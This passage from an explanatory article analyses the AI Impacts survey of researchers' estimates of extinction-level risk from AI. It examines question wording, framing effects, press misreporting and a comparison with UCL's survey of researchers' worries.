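| Control question: human inability to control future advanced AI causes one | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
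| 100-year question: future AI advances cause one within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last column inconsistently, as "greater than 10%" for the three direct questions in their text and as "10% or higher" in their chart. The chart must be right, because if 51% of people had answered the control question with more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

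Everyone got the long-run question and a random one of the three that asked directly about extinction. Grace reports in AI Impacts' FAQ that 97% of respondents answered the long-run question and 95% answered one of the direct ones. Some readers saw that only about a quarter of respondents had answered the 100-year question and concluded that few had answered any question about extinction.

A related complaint, that the extinction figure came from only 162 people, is about the control question in the 2022 survey. The small number was a fair reason for caution, but four times as many people answered the same question in 2023, and the median was again 10%.

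Respondents disagreed widely. For the general question, Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents must have put the chance at 19% or more. For the control question, at least a quarter put it at 29% or more. These high answers pulled the means far above the medians.

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for the general question rose slightly over the same period, from 15.7% to 16.2%, so it is hard to say whether researchers had become less worried. AI Impacts gave its 2024 results the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which does not suggest that the worry had gone away.

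Another team, Zhang and colleagues, asked machine learning researchers the long-run question in 2019 and got a lower number, a median of 2% for "extremely bad".

### Extinction and disempowerment

None of the four questions is about literal extinction alone. A future in which machines rule and people survive without power would count as an extinction-level outcome, and "extremely bad" is broader still. Grace explains in the FAQ that her team was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, whether or not everyone died. She admits that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability is for extinction itself. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind, and she accepts that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary.

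Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about extinction alone in a 2022 forecasting study that Grace and colleagues cite. The AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. The expert groups were small, and the margin around the 3% runs from about 0.5% to 10%, so the result is compatible with the 5% from AI Impacts. But it suggests that AI Impacts would have gotten a somewhat lower figure if it had asked about extinction alone.

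### How much the wording mattered

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the form of a question rather than its substance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in a review of forecasting methods that expert surveys are prone to framing effects. The clearest cases in the 2023 survey are in the questions about timing.

Respondents who were asked for the chance of HLMI by fixed dates put the 50% point 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those asked how many years it would take to reach a given chance. The fixed-date format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, therefore combines both groups' answers.

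The gap between the forecasts for HLMI (2047) and full automation of labor (2116) is larger. It is also illogical, because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference between the answers about tasks and those about jobs. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about jobs had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking first about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. In trial interviews, some people also seemed to include physical work when they thought about jobs but not when they thought about tasks.

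The extinction questions have a similar problem. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause an extinction-level outcome. Someone could also use AI to design a pandemic, for example. So the outcome in the control question cannot be more likely than the outcome in the general question, but respondents gave it a higher median and mean probability in both 2022 and 2023. With samples as large as those of 2023, a gap of 3.2 points between the means would arise by luck less than 1% of the time. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a specific story to be more likely than the broader event that includes it.

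The same people also gave inconsistent answers. On average they gave 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes and later between 14% and 19% to an extinction-level outcome. The first figure should if anything be higher, because "extremely bad" covers more and because the long-run question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Some of them may have thought that humanity could lose its power and still live well, which would make the two answers consistent. But the format probably mattered too, because people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes must leave some probability for the other four.

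Grace and colleagues call the answers to the extinction questions "mostly consistent". That description is reasonable if the aim is to tell a few per cent from practically zero, but too generous if the aim is to tell 5% from 10%.

Some changes of wording made little difference. For example, AI Impacts gave half of those asked about AI safety research an extra example of it, about bias in AI models, and that half wanted to prioritise the research about as much as the other half did.

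### Lightning and small probabilities

Another result by Karger and colleagues poses a more serious challenge. They showed some college graduates examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

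If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the 5% would mean very little. Grace gives several replies in AI Impacts' FAQ:

- Someone who really believes in a tiny chance, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how they would get to 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or more. If 5% was a confused way of writing a tiny number, it is unclear what those answers meant.
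- As far as she knows, the effect has been seen only once. Even if it is real, the lower answers may not be the more reliable ones.
- People who think more about AI risk come across more examples of unlikely events, so their estimates should be lower. In fact, those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little.

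The first two replies are good arguments against the idea that people typed the wrong number. The last is weaker because, as Grace and colleagues point out, people who already find the risk worrying are more likely to spend time thinking about it. None of the four fully addresses the possibility that respondents had no settled number in mind and would have given a very different one after a different introduction. AI researchers are used to working with probabilities, so their answers would probably change less than the graduates' did, but nobody has tested this on them.

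### Errors in the press

The usual headline in January 2024 was "There's a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction". It leaves out disempowerment and presents the median of the respondents' guesses as if it were a measured probability.

New Scientist reported that almost 58% of researchers saw a 5% chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. In fact, 58% is the share who put the chance at *at least* 5%. Since 38% of all respondents put it at 10% or more, at most about 20% put it between 5% and 10%. One in ten put it at 25% or more.

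The Independent's figure of 48% applies only to the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. They make up about a third of all respondents. Nearly four in five of the remaining respondents also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Decrypt misreported the probability as a share of researchers, writing of "only around 5%" of them. This makes concern look like a fringe view, although a majority of respondents gave a chance of 5% or higher.

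The popular science site IFLScience quoted the general question in full, including the part about disempowerment, but called the 5% figure the "mean prediction", when the mean was 16.2%.

TIME's profile of Grace made a different mistake by saying that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research. In the survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritise this research more than it does, up from 49% in 2016.

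Some of these errors, including those by Decrypt and IFLScience and New Scientist's omission of "at least", made researchers look less worried than they were. Confusion is therefore a more likely cause than a bias towards alarm. The results include two kinds of percentage, probabilities and shares of people, and both often fall near the same few numbers.

Academic writers have made similar slips. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk within 100 years" was 14.4%. That is the correct mean for the 100-year question, but the description leaves out disempowerment. The paper also lists the figure above estimates by well-known individuals, which range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and notes that people define "doom" in different ways. A reader who saw this figure and the newspapers' 5% separately could easily think they came from different surveys.

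Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, avoid the problem by reporting the question, the median, the mean and the number of answers together. They put an adapted version of the general question to people attending a talk at Harvard about the danger of superhuman AI. Even before the talk, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. They attribute the difference between these answers and those of AI researchers partly to who attends such a talk, and partly to changes in the question, which told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

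### What the headlines left out

The most important omission from headlines that gave only the 5% figure was that 68% of respondents were optimists. An optimist can also worry about catastrophe, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome.

The question about eleven possible AI-related problems also got less attention. It asked how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years.

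| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

When Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came only seventh. That scenario is close to what the control question describes. The answers do not show whether people rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely or because they thought it terrible. Misinformation is already common, so people probably rated it highly in large part because they thought it likely.

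Of the 671 respondents asked about concerns over future risks from AI, 55% thought the concerns were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents were also divided on what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose slower progress, and about 38% chose faster progress.

### The 3% who worry most about extinction

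UCL's larger 2024 survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%).

The 3% is partly a result of how the team categorized answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4% before rounding), although AI Impacts' control question covers many of the same concerns. Together the three total 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. Even 8.4% would be a small minority, but the most common worry reached only 10.6%.

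More importantly, AI Impacts asked how likely an extinction-level outcome was, while UCL asked what worried researchers most. A researcher can put the chance of such an outcome at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which they may think almost certain to do harm. UCL's result therefore does not show that the other 97% think extinction impossible. The two surveys largely agree on what worries researchers most, since AI Impacts' respondents also put misinformation well ahead of a catastrophe from badly set goals.

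Researchers who give a 5% chance of losing everything may believe that figure and still name something else as their greatest worry. People often worry more about harms that are near, or that they could do something about, than about larger and more distant ones. Many smokers, for example, accept that smoking may kill them but worry more about money. Naming another worry is still some reason to doubt that a researcher really believes the 5%. The UCL result is a reason to doubt that most researchers worry much about the 5% from day to day, but AI Impacts never claimed that they did.

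O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that such questions hide disagreement, treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and leave no room for anyone who would describe the risks differently. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is no alternative to guessing, because a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already betting on a guess about the harms and benefits. She would prefer the stated guesses of many well-informed people to the unstated guesses of a few officials.

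The criticism that disagreement was hidden applies more to the headlines than to the survey, since AI Impacts published the full spread of answers. UCL's question also leaves something out, because it doesn't measure how strongly respondents hold the worry they name. The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't mean knowing how companies, governments and machines will behave over the next century, and the framing effects suggest that many respondents made up their numbers on the spot. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure of 5%, but a weaker reason not to ask, because the question revealed that a majority of respondents put the chance at 5% or more under all four wordings.
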